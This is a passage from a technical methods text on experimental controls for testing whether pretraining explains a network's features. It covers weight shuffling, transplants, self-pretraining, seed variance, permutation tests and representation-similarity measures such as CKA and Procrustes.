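Shinnick and colleagues also added random noise to the pretrained weights, which usually lowered accuracy. Noise is a less precise control than shuffling because it changes the scale of the weights as well as their arrangement. Noise with standard deviation τ raises the variance of the weights from σ² to σ² + τ². With σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the weights become more than twice as large on average. This could explain why the largest amount of noise reduced accuracy on sorting to 37.9%, compared with 82.7% for networks trained from scratch.

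*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026), a later, similar study, used both controls on one task. The networks had to follow a chain of up to four links between items listed in random order. Scale-matched and shuffled networks both did significantly worse than networks with intact pretrained weights.

### Transplanting some of the layers

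In a partial transplant, the researcher copies the pretrained weights into some layers, randomly initializes the rest, and trains the whole network. This preserves the features in the copied layers but destroys any fit between them and the other layers. In ResNet-50, Raghu and colleagues found that copying the first layer alone sped up learning more than adding any later group of layers did. They could also halve the width of the upper layers and start them from random weights without reducing accuracy or slowing learning. The useful features were therefore mostly in the lowest layers.

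It is harder to interpret a transplant that fails. In the look-up task, Shinnick and colleagues' 2025 networks had these accuracies:

| Pretraining procedure | All weights copied | Only attention copied | Only MLPs copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Balancing nested brackets | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

After pretraining on copying, transplanting the attention layers alone was enough to give the benefit, and adding the other pretrained weights removed most of it. A researcher who tested only the full transplant would have wrongly concluded that this pretraining was almost useless for the task. After pretraining on brackets, transplanting only the attention layers or only the MLPs gave no benefit. The two may work only in combination, or the benefit may depend on the embeddings, which started out random in both partial transplants.

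*Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) found that attention-only transplants generally held up better than full ones as procedural pretraining got longer, and attributed part of the damage from excessive pretraining to the MLPs. So a pretrained network might lack a feature because one component has become too specialised, even though another component would have helped.

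For language models, the embedding table is the first component to test, because in Zhou and colleagues' addition experiment the pretrained table was enough to raise GPT-2-small's accuracy to 100%. A cleaner version of the experiment would shuffle the pretrained weights in all the other layers instead of drawing new ones at random, so that the network differed from the fully pretrained one only in how those weights were arranged.

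### Building the suspected feature by hand

Copying a pretrained layer transfers its other properties along with its learned features. Raghu and colleagues avoided this by generating Gabor filters from a formula, scaling them to the size of the pretrained filters, and using them as the first layer of an otherwise randomly initialized network. This network learned as fast as one with the pretrained first layer, which is strong evidence that the layer's benefit came from the filters themselves.

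*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar with attention, and it failed. In networks pretrained on a procedure and then trained on look-up, some attention heads (units that each select which tokens to read) focused on very few tokens. The paper measured this by the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attention on token i. Five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about two tokens. The other three had an entropy of about 3.0, equivalent to 20 tokens.

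Copying only the three most focused heads preserved the benefit of pretraining, while copying the three least focused heads gave no benefit. Jiang and colleagues then added a penalty to networks without pretraining that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. These networks did much worse than the pretrained ones. The benefit must therefore come from which tokens the heads focus on, and the low entropy is a side effect.

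The same method would suit the addition dispute. A researcher could build an embedding table for the numbers from waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, plus a long wave for approximate size, and scale it to match the pretrained table. If GPT-2-small learned addition as well with this table as with the pretrained one, the waves would be enough to explain the benefit. If it learned less well, the pretrained table would have to contain something else that helps.

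### Pretraining on noise or random labels

Shuffled weights have never been part of a working network, so the researcher may want a control that has been through real training but hasn't learned anything meaningful. One option is to pretrain with random targets, which keeps the inputs, the optimiser and the number of steps the same but destroys the relation between inputs and targets.

*Target Noise* (Wang and Alkhalifah, 2026) trained a network to reproduce random noise for 200 steps, then switched it to a real picture. Networks of this kind each learn a single image, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and outputting its brightness. The noise-trained network started on the picture with a larger error than an ordinary randomly initialized network, but its error was lower within 100 steps, and it recovered fine detail sooner.

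They explain this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output for every other input. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the error divides into patterns that shrink independently. Pattern i shrinks as

eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0)·exp(−λᵢt),

so a pattern with λ = 0.01 takes 100 times as long to learn as one with λ = 1. In the untrained network, smooth patterns had much larger values of λ than detailed ones. Pretraining on noise made the values more even, so the network learned fine detail earlier.

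Pretraining on meaningless targets can therefore make a network learn faster later. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison doesn't count the 200 steps of pretraining. Faster learning also didn't help when the task was to remove noise from a picture, because the pretrained network began to reproduce the noise after about 1,500 steps, while the ordinary network was still improving. These experiments all involve fitting single images, so the results may not carry over to classifiers or language models.

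For classifiers, the equivalent control keeps the pretraining photographs but assigns their labels at random, so the network can only memorise the labels. The network could still learn features such as edges or textures, because it has to tell the photographs apart. If it learns the feature under study, the correct labels weren't needed, but the feature may still have come from the photographs. Fu and colleagues' Unigram Replace network is a similar control for text, with random numbers in place of random labels.

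### Pretraining on the task's own data

Self-pretraining tests whether outside data is necessary. The researcher first trains the network using only the task's own training inputs, with the kind of objective used in ordinary pretraining, either filling in hidden parts of the input or predicting each next token. The researcher then trains the network on the task itself.

*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) tested self-pretraining on Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks with very long inputs. Transformers averaged 74.3% when trained from scratch and 86.2% after self-pretraining. S4, an architecture designed for long sequences, improved only from 86.1% to 86.8%. Self-pretraining therefore removed most of S4's apparent advantage over the Transformer without any new data.

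Extra training time doesn't seem to explain the result. Amos and colleagues trained the from-scratch networks until performance stopped improving, and they report significant gains from self-pretraining even when both arms had the same compute. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 61.5% on a task about nested operations on lists of numbers, which is puzzling because the numbers are random and the network can rarely work out a hidden one. The network may have learned the structure of the lists, or it may have benefited from a better scale of weights. Testing a copy of the self-pretrained network with shuffled weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

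Pretraining on text also helped Pythia, a language model with 70 million weights, classify small grey images, each presented as a long row of pixels. Its accuracy was 52.6% without the pretraining and 67.4% with it. Pythia can't have learned what the objects look like from text, so the gain must come from something more general, such as weight scale or useful patterns of attention.

Self-pretraining also works on ordinary text. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) found in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* that self-pretrained models did better on 7 of 10 datasets than standard models pretrained on large collections of text. When they pretrained on one task's data and fine-tuned on another's, the network gained more than half as much from pretraining as a standard model did in 88% of cases.

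In the addition experiment, self-pretraining would mean training the network to predict every token of sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93", not just the answer. The operands are random, so predicting them would teach the network little except their range. If it learned Fourier features anyway, then a network does not need ordinary text to learn them.

### Pretraining on simple procedures

Procedural pretraining replaces text with the output of a short program. It keeps the training objective and still trains the network on structured sequences, but without words or facts. The program's symbols usually don't correspond to the task's tokens, so in the small networks the researchers reset every token's embedding to the average pretrained vector. Any benefit must then come from the other layers.

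Small changes to how the pretraining data is generated can remove the benefit of pretraining. In Shinnick and colleagues' 2025 study, networks pretrained on four types of nested bracket reached 98.3% accuracy on look-up. When the brackets had to match but didn't have to nest, accuracy was 7.3%, slightly below the 11.3% of networks trained from scratch. The benefit also disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each pretraining sequence, which preserves the frequency of each token. The amount of pretraining and the token frequencies therefore can't explain the benefit.

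Pretraining on a procedure can also hurt performance. Networks pretrained to track a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out, scored 21.3% on sorting, while networks trained from scratch scored 82.7%. Because results can depend this much on the procedure, it is important to choose it before seeing them. If a researcher tries ten procedures and reports the one that best matches the pretrained arm, some of the match will be luck.

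Jiang and colleagues found that a short period of procedural pretraining also improved a larger language model, with 1.3 billion weights. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell from 28.8 to 27.3. But they applied the weight-shuffling test only to their small networks, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depends on the arrangement of the weights.

Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 135 and 360 million weights on the stack task, then on ordinary text, and finally on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The stack task added only about 1% to the training data, but it improved the smaller model's score on one set of questions by 3.9 points, averaged over nine networks. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out, gave worse results than no procedural pretraining. All these models predicted ordinary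 text about equally well, so matching two arms on pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that they start the task with equally useful weights.

Training on the stack task before the text was much more effective than mixing the two, and training on it after the text gave no benefit. This supports the idea that early training can have a lasting influence through the weights it produces, even after billions of tokens of other data.

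### Reading the results together

The following table applies when the pretrained network has the feature and every control has mastered the task. Every row after the first also requires that the from-scratch network lack the feature.

| Control that also learns the feature | Claim it supports | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | The task alone can produce the feature, though pretraining may speed it up | Pretraining is necessary |
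| Scale-matched | The scale of the weights is enough | Inherited features are necessary |
| Shuffled, but not scale-matched | The distribution of weight values is enough, for example a few very large weights | Inherited features are necessary |
| Noise or random labels, but not shuffled | Earlier training on these inputs is enough | Meaningful targets are necessary |
| Self-pretrained, but not noise or random labels | The pretraining objective can produce the feature from the task's own inputs | Outside data is necessary |
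| Procedural, but not self-pretrained | Practice with structured sequences is enough | Ordinary text or photographs are necessary |
| Pretrained embeddings with other layers shuffled, but not fully shuffled | The pretrained encoding of the inputs is enough | The pretrained arrangement of later layers is necessary |
| None | Something learned from the outside data carries over in the later layers, alone or together with the embeddings | Scale, extra training or input encoding is enough |

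A control can show that one cause is enough to produce an effect without showing that it produced the effect in the pretrained network. For example, a scale-matched network might learn a feature from the task, while the pretrained network already had that feature from pretraining. Measuring the feature in the pretrained network before fine-tuning helps to show whether it came from pretraining or from the task.

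The smallest adequate set has four arms: a pretrained network, one trained from scratch, one that starts from shuffled pretrained weights, and one self-pretrained on the task's own data. The shuffled network controls for both the scale and the distribution of the weights, so a separate scale-matched arm is needed only if the shuffled network learns the feature. The self-pretrained network controls for the pretraining objective and the extra training. Language models need a fifth arm that keeps the pretrained embedding table intact and shuffles the weights in all other layers.

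None of these arms requires a new round of large-scale pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' from-scratch GPT-2-XL processed 27,400 examples 500 times, or about 270 million tokens, assuming 20 tokens per example. Fu and colleagues pretrained each of their altered-text networks on 10 billion tokens, about 36 times as many. Altered-text and procedural pretraining are worth the extra compute mainly when the four or five arms that need less compute suggest that outside data matters and the researcher wants to know what in that data is responsible.

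## How many training runs are needed, and which of them are independent?

Control arms are only informative if the differences between arms are larger than those between runs of the same arm. Suppose a researcher trains one pretrained and one from-scratch network, and a probe for some feature gives kappas of 0.80 and 0.65. If the standard deviation of kappa across runs of the same arm is 0.10, two such runs will differ by at least 0.15 about 29% of the time. The gap could easily be chance, and one run per arm isn't enough to tell, because estimating the spread within an arm takes at least two runs of that arm.

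Testing the same two networks on a million more inputs would make both kappas more precise, but it wouldn't show how another pair of networks would behave.

### How much networks vary between seeds

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues measured this variation in image classifiers in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020). They trained ten networks of each architecture, changing only the random starting weights and keeping the order of the training images the same. The ten networks with their main architecture had similar accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9%, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

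To compare the representations, they ran 1,000 images through each network and measured the distance between a layer's activations for every pair of images. They scored the similarity of two networks as the squared correlation between their distances, so 100% means that both networks separate the images in the same proportions. The first layers were very similar, but the score fell with depth, to 44% in the main architecture and 71% in another. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the lowest score was 62%. Changing the starting weights altered the representations about as much as training on different photographs of the same categories.

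The size of the variation depends on the measurement. In the last layer of the main architecture, the score was 44% for individual images but 88% for the average activations of each category. It also rose from 44% to 74% when Mehrer and colleagues used a different formula for distance. Researchers therefore have to estimate the variation for the measurement they will use. Longer training does not reduce the variation, since the networks' last layers were most alike after one pass through the data and grew apart as accuracy improved.

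Language models also vary between training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, and so were the results of probes for seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and sentiment. Individual answers were less stable, and on multiple-choice science questions the kappa for agreement between two runs' answers settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

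These results are compatible with the image experiments, because a probe can recover the same property from two networks that arrange their inputs differently. A study that relies on probes may therefore need fewer runs than one that compares whole representations.

Agreement between answers can also hide differences in confidence. If one network gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both choose the same answer. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) instead measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The divergence is zero for identical predictions and about 0.31 in this example.

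Some runs go wrong. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who picked three of those ten at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one of them.

The pretraining seed still affects a network's answers after fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each checkpoint five times. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, two fine-tuned networks gave the same answer 93.6% of the time if they came from the same checkpoint and 90.1% if they came from different ones. On questions where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer, those figures fell to 88.3% and 81.9%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

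### Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared pretrained and from-scratch networks in detail. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, photographs, clipart and quick hand drawings, with 50,000 training images in each case. They also trained the same architecture from random weights.

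To test whether the benefit of pretraining comes from reusing visual features, one experiment trained both the pretrained and the from-scratch network on images from the new task that had been cut into square blocks and shuffled. Smaller blocks destroy more of the shapes, and shuffling single pixels leaves only the distribution of colours.

As the blocks shrank, the relative accuracy advantage of pretraining fell for photographs and clipart, as feature reuse predicts, but not for drawings. The pretrained networks also kept learning quickly when the pixels were fully shuffled, while the from-scratch networks slowed sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this remaining benefit to low-level image statistics. The scale of the weights could also explain it, since Raghu and colleagues' scale-matched networks learned faster without pretrained features.

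They then compared pairs of trained networks using CKA (centred kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two representations are. For chest X-rays, the scores at five depths were:

| Pair | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned networks | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned network and its checkpoint before fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
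| Fine-tuned and from-scratch | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Two from-scratch networks | 0.002 | 0.009 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned networks resemble each other, but the from-scratch networks resemble neither the fine-tuned networks nor each other. A researcher who trained one network per arm would have seen only the comparison between arms (third row) and might have blamed pretraining for the low scores, even though two from-scratch networks differ from each other about as much (fourth row).

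The near-zero scores are surprising, though, because Mehrer and colleagues found very similar first layers across seeds, and they cite earlier work in which CKA matched corresponding layers of networks with different starting weights. The way Neyshabur and colleagues computed CKA may have lowered the scores, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the values.

Neyshabur and colleagues also report that two fine-tuned networks make more similar mistakes than two from-scratch ones. On clipart, the fine-tuned pair had 1,203 test images that only one network got wrong, and the from-scratch pair had 1,631. But the from-scratch networks were also less accurate, at about 58% compared with 74%. The difference almost disappears after correcting for chance agreement, with a kappa of 0.79 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.77 for the from-scratch pair. The kappa between a fine-tuned and a from-scratch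 network is 0.49. It is lower partly because the two networks differ in accuracy, which would limit the kappa to 0.64 even if the from-scratch network also got wrong every image that the fine-tuned one did.

The clearest difference was in the loss basins. The fine-tuned networks were linearly connected, and some points on the line between two of them performed slightly better than either network. This was true even when one network was fine-tuned on photographs and the other on clipart. A clear barrier, where accuracy dropped, always separated two from-scratch networks. The weights of the from-scratch pairs were about 780 to 820 units apart on the photographs, clipart and drawings, compared with 180 to 220 for the fine-tuned pairs.

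These comparisons are confounded because the two fine-tuned networks started from identical weights, while the two from-scratch networks started from different ones. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore trained further from-scratch pairs from identical random weights. The barriers were slightly smaller but still large, so a shared starting point isn't enough to keep two networks in one basin. They didn't run this control for CKA, so it is unclear how much of the feature similarity comes from the shared start.

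A larger problem is that every fine-tuned network came from the same checkpoint, so their similarity may reflect what ImageNet pretraining does in general or only the solution that one pretraining run reached. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) suggests that shared ancestry matters a great deal. Language models fine-tuned from a checkpoint and from further-pretrained versions of it were far better connected than models fine-tuned from independently pretrained checkpoints.

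### Counting pretraining runs and fine-tuning runs

The variation in the pretrained arm has two sources, the pretraining run and the fine-tuning run. Let Y be the measurement for fine-tuning run j of pretraining run i:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average for this kind of pretraining, a is the deviation due to the pretraining run, with standard deviation σa, and b is the deviation due to fine-tuning, with standard deviation σb. With k pretraining runs and m fine-tunings of each, the variance of the pretrained arm's mean is

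σa²/k + σb²/(km).

More fine-tunings shrink only the second term. Suppose σa = 0.06 and σb = 0.03:

| Pretraining runs (k) | Fine-tunings of each (m) | Total fine-tunings | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.015 |

With a single pretrained checkpoint, the standard error can't fall below 0.06, however many times the researcher fine-tunes it. Using 20 fine-tuned copies would also make the estimate look more precise than it is. Their results would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.03/√20, or 0.007, which is about nine times too small.

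One of Sellam and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate of both quantities. They froze each of the 25 checkpoints and trained five small classifiers on top of it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured each classifier's gender bias as the correlation between its preferences and the real gender balance of 60 occupations. Averages over the five classifiers on each checkpoint were 0.45 ± 0.11, while averages over random sets of five, regardless of checkpoint, were 0.45 ± 0.05.

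If the ± figures are standard deviations, then

σa² + σb²/5 = 0.11² and (σa² + σb²)/5 = 0.05²,

which gives σa ≈ 0.11 and σb ≈ 0.02. Because the published figures are rounded, σb could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.07, but σa must be at least 0.10. Training a whole network would probably add more variation than training a small classifier on a frozen one, so σb may be larger in a fine-tuning study.

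Sellam and colleagues also took five of the checkpoints and trained 25 more classifiers on each. Two of the five had average biases of 0.37 and 0.57, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009), even though their pretraining runs differed only in their seeds. If one of those runs had also used a new pretraining method, a researcher could have credited the method with a difference caused by the seed.

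Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' addition experiment trained GPT-2-small with five seeds, but every run used the same pretrained embedding table, so all five depend on one pretraining run.

The best number of fine-tunings per checkpoint depends on cost. If a pretraining run costs C times as much as a fine-tuning run, the smallest variance for a fixed budget comes from

m = (σb/σa)·√C.

With σa = 0.06, σb = 0.03 and C = 36, m is 3. Several fine-tunings can also show whether copies of one checkpoint fall into separate groups, as Juneja and colleagues' copies of BERT did. That split doesn't seem to be just a reordering of units, since they tried to align the copies' neurons and found that the neurons already matched.

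Different kinds of repetition support claims of different breadth:

| What the researcher repeats | What the repetition covers |
|---|---|
| Measurements on more inputs or neurons | These particular networks |
| Fine-tuning of one checkpoint | Networks fine-tuned from that checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning from several points in one pretraining run | That pretraining run at different lengths |
| Pretraining with new seeds | This pretraining data and method |
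| Pretraining with new data or methods | Pretraining more broadly |
| Training from new random weights | From-scratch training with this method |

Checkpoints from one pretraining run share most of their history, so they are not a good substitute for separate runs. Neyshabur and colleagues found little difference between networks fine-tuned from the checkpoints saved after 29, 30 and 31 passes through ImageNet, even though the pretraining network's accuracy jumped at that point.

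A balanced design uses k pretrained checkpoints and k random starting points, and trains m networks from each. Both arms then include pairs of networks that share a starting point, so the researcher can separate the effect of a shared start from the effect of pretraining.

### Testing whole networks

A permutation test suits a study with few runs because it doesn't assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution. If the starting weights make no difference, the labels "pretrained" and "from scratch" are arbitrary. The researcher calculates the gap between the two averages, then reassigns the labels in every possible way and recalculates the gap each time. The p-value is the proportion of these assignments that give a gap at least as large as the original one.

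Suppose three pretrained networks have kappas of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.62, and three from-scratch networks have 0.70, 0.55 and 0.48. There are 20 ways to label three of the six networks as pretrained. Only two of these, the actual labeling and the one that swaps 0.62 with 0.70, give pretrained networks an average lead at least as large as the observed one. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, even though the averages differ by 0.23.

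The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be:

| Runs per arm | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, the result can reach p = 0.05 only if every pretrained network scores higher than every from-scratch one and the researcher predicted that direction beforehand. Five runs per arm are a more sensible minimum. They also let the researcher test a few features, because the same complete separation then gives a one-sided p of 0.004, which is low enough to survive a standard correction for 12 tests.

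Whether five runs are enough depends on the size of the effect. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference d with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs roughly 16σ²/d² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With the earlier values, σ is √(0.06² + 0.03²), or 0.067. A difference of 0.10 then takes about eight runs per arm, and a difference of 0.05 takes 29. Each run in the pretrained arm needs its own pretraining run. If you can't do that many, a non-significant result isn't evidence that the arms are the same. Showing that they are takes an equivalence test.

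A permutation test has to permute whole networks. If each pretrained checkpoint has several fine-tuned copies, the researcher first averages the copies' results, then permutes the averages. The researcher also has to average the from-scratch results in groups of the same size, because averages vary less than results from single runs.

Similarity scores such as CKA each compare a pair of networks, so scores that share a network are not independent. Mehrer and colleagues' ten networks per architecture form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network affects nine scores. Treating the 45 scores as independent would overstate the evidence. A valid test is to repeatedly shuffle the pretrained and from-scratch labels among the networks and recalculate the average similarity within and between arms. Swapping the two labels throughout leaves that comparison unchanged,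 so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, with three networks per arm and 2/252, or 0.008, with five.

Permuting inputs or neurons tests only whether these particular networks differ. But the choice of inputs does add some uncertainty, as does the choice of pretraining seeds. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for both. It resamples the set of seeds and the set of test examples, each at random with replacement, and recalculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies.

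"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" compares two ways of reducing gender bias by swapping pronouns in the pretraining text, with 25 networks for each. Average bias was 0.19 when networks were pretrained on the altered text from the start, and 0.26 when they were trained on it only for a short period at the end. The paper's Multi-Bootstrap method gave a p-value of 0.005 when resampling only the seeds, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. The method's mathematical guarantee holds for large numbers of seeds and examples, so it is less reliable with five networks per arm.

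### When only one pretrained checkpoint exists

For most large models, only one pretrained checkpoint is available. A researcher can still fine-tune it several times and compare those runs with several trained from scratch. A permutation test on the runs is valid for a claim about that checkpoint, such as "networks fine-tuned from this release of GPT-2 represent the last digit more accurately than networks trained from scratch". The test doesn't support the claim that pretraining on web text has this effect.

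A published checkpoint may be unusual. The original BERT did better than all 25 of Sellam and colleagues' versions at recognising duplicate questions, and worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Part of the gap is due to training differences, as they couldn't obtain the exact original data and trained for twice as many steps. When one side of a comparison has only a single checkpoint, they recommend reporting where its result falls in the other side's distribution and making no claim about how much it would vary between training runs.

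The researcher can also work out how large σa would have to be to explain the result. Suppose the arms differ by 0.30 and the standard error from all other sources is 0.02. The gap would be within two standard errors only if σa were at least about 0.15. If σa for the same measurement is 0.06 in a set of models with many pretraining seeds, an unusual checkpoint is an unlikely explanation. This is weaker evidence than new pretraining runs would be, because it assumes that σa is similar for those models and the one being studied.

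If the question can be studied in a smaller model, it is better to use one that has already been trained with many seeds. Each of Sellam and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 4.5 days on 16 specialised chips, but all 25 checkpoints are public. The PolyPythias models are also public, with 154 checkpoints from each run.

### Sharing the order of the data

Matching the data order removes a confound, and it could also reduce noise. If n pretrained runs and n from-scratch runs form pairs with the same order, the variance of the average difference is

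(σP² + σS² − 2ρσPσS)/n,

where σP and σS are the standard deviations in the two arms and ρ is the correlation between paired results. With five pairs and both standard deviations at 0.06, the standard error is 0.038 if ρ = 0, 0.036 if ρ = 0.1 and 0.027 if ρ = 0.5.

Training a pretrained and a from-scratch network on the same data order probably makes their results only slightly correlated. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that very small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. If a tiny change can separate two runs with the same starting weights, a shared data order is unlikely to produce similar results in networks whose starting weights are entirely different.

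Pairing works much better when the networks also share a checkpoint. In Sellam and colleagues' experiment, bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original checkpoints and from 0.0 to 0.4 after brief further pretraining on the altered text. The ranges overlap, but comparing each checkpoint with its own further-pretrained version showed an average reduction of 0.16 (p = 0.001). A researcher can likewise pair each pretrained checkpoint with a shuffled copy of itself for the shuffled-weight arm.

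A paired permutation test can only swap labels within pairs, so it has fewer possible labellings than an unpaired test. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings, which makes the smallest possible one-sided p 0.03, compared with 0.004 for an unpaired test with five runs per arm. A paired test needs eight pairs to reach 0.004. With five runs per arm and a correlation near zero between paired runs, it makes sense to share the data order but analyse the arms as unpaired. This is usually conservative if the correlation is positive.

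Each pair should have a different order. If all ten runs used the same one, the results would apply only to that order, and the spread between runs would leave out any variation that the order causes.

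## How can the features of two networks be compared?

The order of hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out that hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. If unit 5 responds to even numbers in one network and to numbers near 100 in another, the two networks may still have the same features, because the second network's even-number unit could be unit 212.

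Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint are an exception, since they start with their units in the same order and may keep it. Juneja and colleagues found that the neurons in their copies of BERT already matched. Comparing units by index could therefore make the pretrained networks look consistent and the from-scratch networks look inconsistent, even if the from-scratch networks had all learned the same features in different units.

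Two networks can also store the same features in rotated directions, so that no unit in one matches any unit in the other. A useful measure has to be insensitive to such differences, and the common measures vary in how insensitive they are.

### Linear CKA

To calculate CKA, a researcher runs both networks on the same n inputs and records one layer's activations in each. This gives a table X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

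CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, with one unit from each network, and the entry is large if the two units rise and fall together.

You can also compute CKA by comparing inputs instead of units. For each pair of inputs, the dot product of their activations in a network measures how similarly that network represents them. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of dot products, so it doesn't require matching units between the networks.

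The formula in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* also squares the two norms in the denominator, so a network compared with itself generally doesn't score 1. Implementations are worth checking for the same squaring.

CKA stays the same if the units are reordered, if the whole representation is rotated or reflected, or if every activation is multiplied by the same constant. It changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity because they proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs.

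They also tested whether CKA could match layers across ten image networks that differed in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, while the best version of canonical correlation analysis, an older method, did so 15.1% of the time. In Transformers, all the methods they tried did reasonably well. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other is also useful in a pretraining study, since the pretrained and from-scratch networks may develop the same representation at different depths.

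Too few inputs can inflate CKA. For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with p units and n inputs, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.06 for 64 units but 0.62 for 1,600 units, the width of GPT-2-XL. Using many more inputs than units reduces the problem, as does an unbiased version of CKA, which the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among CKA's variants.

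### A missing feature that CKA barely registers

Suppose network A has two independent features, with variances of 100 and 1, and network B has only the stronger one. In Kornblith and colleagues' formula, each pair of matching directions counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so

CKA = (100 × 100) / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995.

B lacks half of A's features, but the score is almost perfect. If B had only the weaker feature, CKA would be 0.01.

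Procrustes distance is somewhat more sensitive. The researcher centres both tables, divides each by its Frobenius norm, and then rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is the mismatch that remains:

d = min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where R is a rotation or reflection. The distance runs from 0 to √2. *Geometric Stability* (2026) converts it into a similarity score, which simplifies to 1 − d²/2. In the example, d is about 0.10 and the similarity is 0.995. The missing feature lowers the score by 0.005, about 100 times as much as it lowers CKA.

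*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one direction changes, CKA depends on the square of that direction's variance, while a score closely related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) likewise found that CKA is insensitive to meaningful differences in low-variance directions, and that Procrustes performed consistently well on its tests.

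Procrustes requires both tables to have the same number of columns, as they do when the two networks share an architecture. Researchers sometimes reduce both tables to a smaller number of strong directions first. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) treats the number of directions kept as a choice that can affect the result. In the example, keeping only the strongest direction in each network would remove A's second feature and make the match perfect.

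Neither score is a good test for a particular missing feature, even though that feature could be important to the task. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the harder feature had only about a tenth of the easier one's variance. If a network had just two features at that ratio, losing the harder one would still leave a CKA of 0.995, which looks like agreement.

### Model stitching

In model stitching, a researcher joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a new linear layer. The researcher trains only this layer and keeps both networks frozen. If the combined network does the task well, a linear map can convert the lower layers' activations into inputs that the upper layers can use.

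Stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. In the example, B's upper layers can work with the output of A's lower layers, because the linear layer can discard the feature that B doesn't use. If A's upper layers rely on both features, they can't work with the output of B's lower layers. The researcher should therefore stitch in both directions.

Because the stitching layer is trained on the task, it may solve part of the task itself. Stitching the lower layers of an untrained network to the same upper layers shows how much the stitching layer can do without trained features below it.

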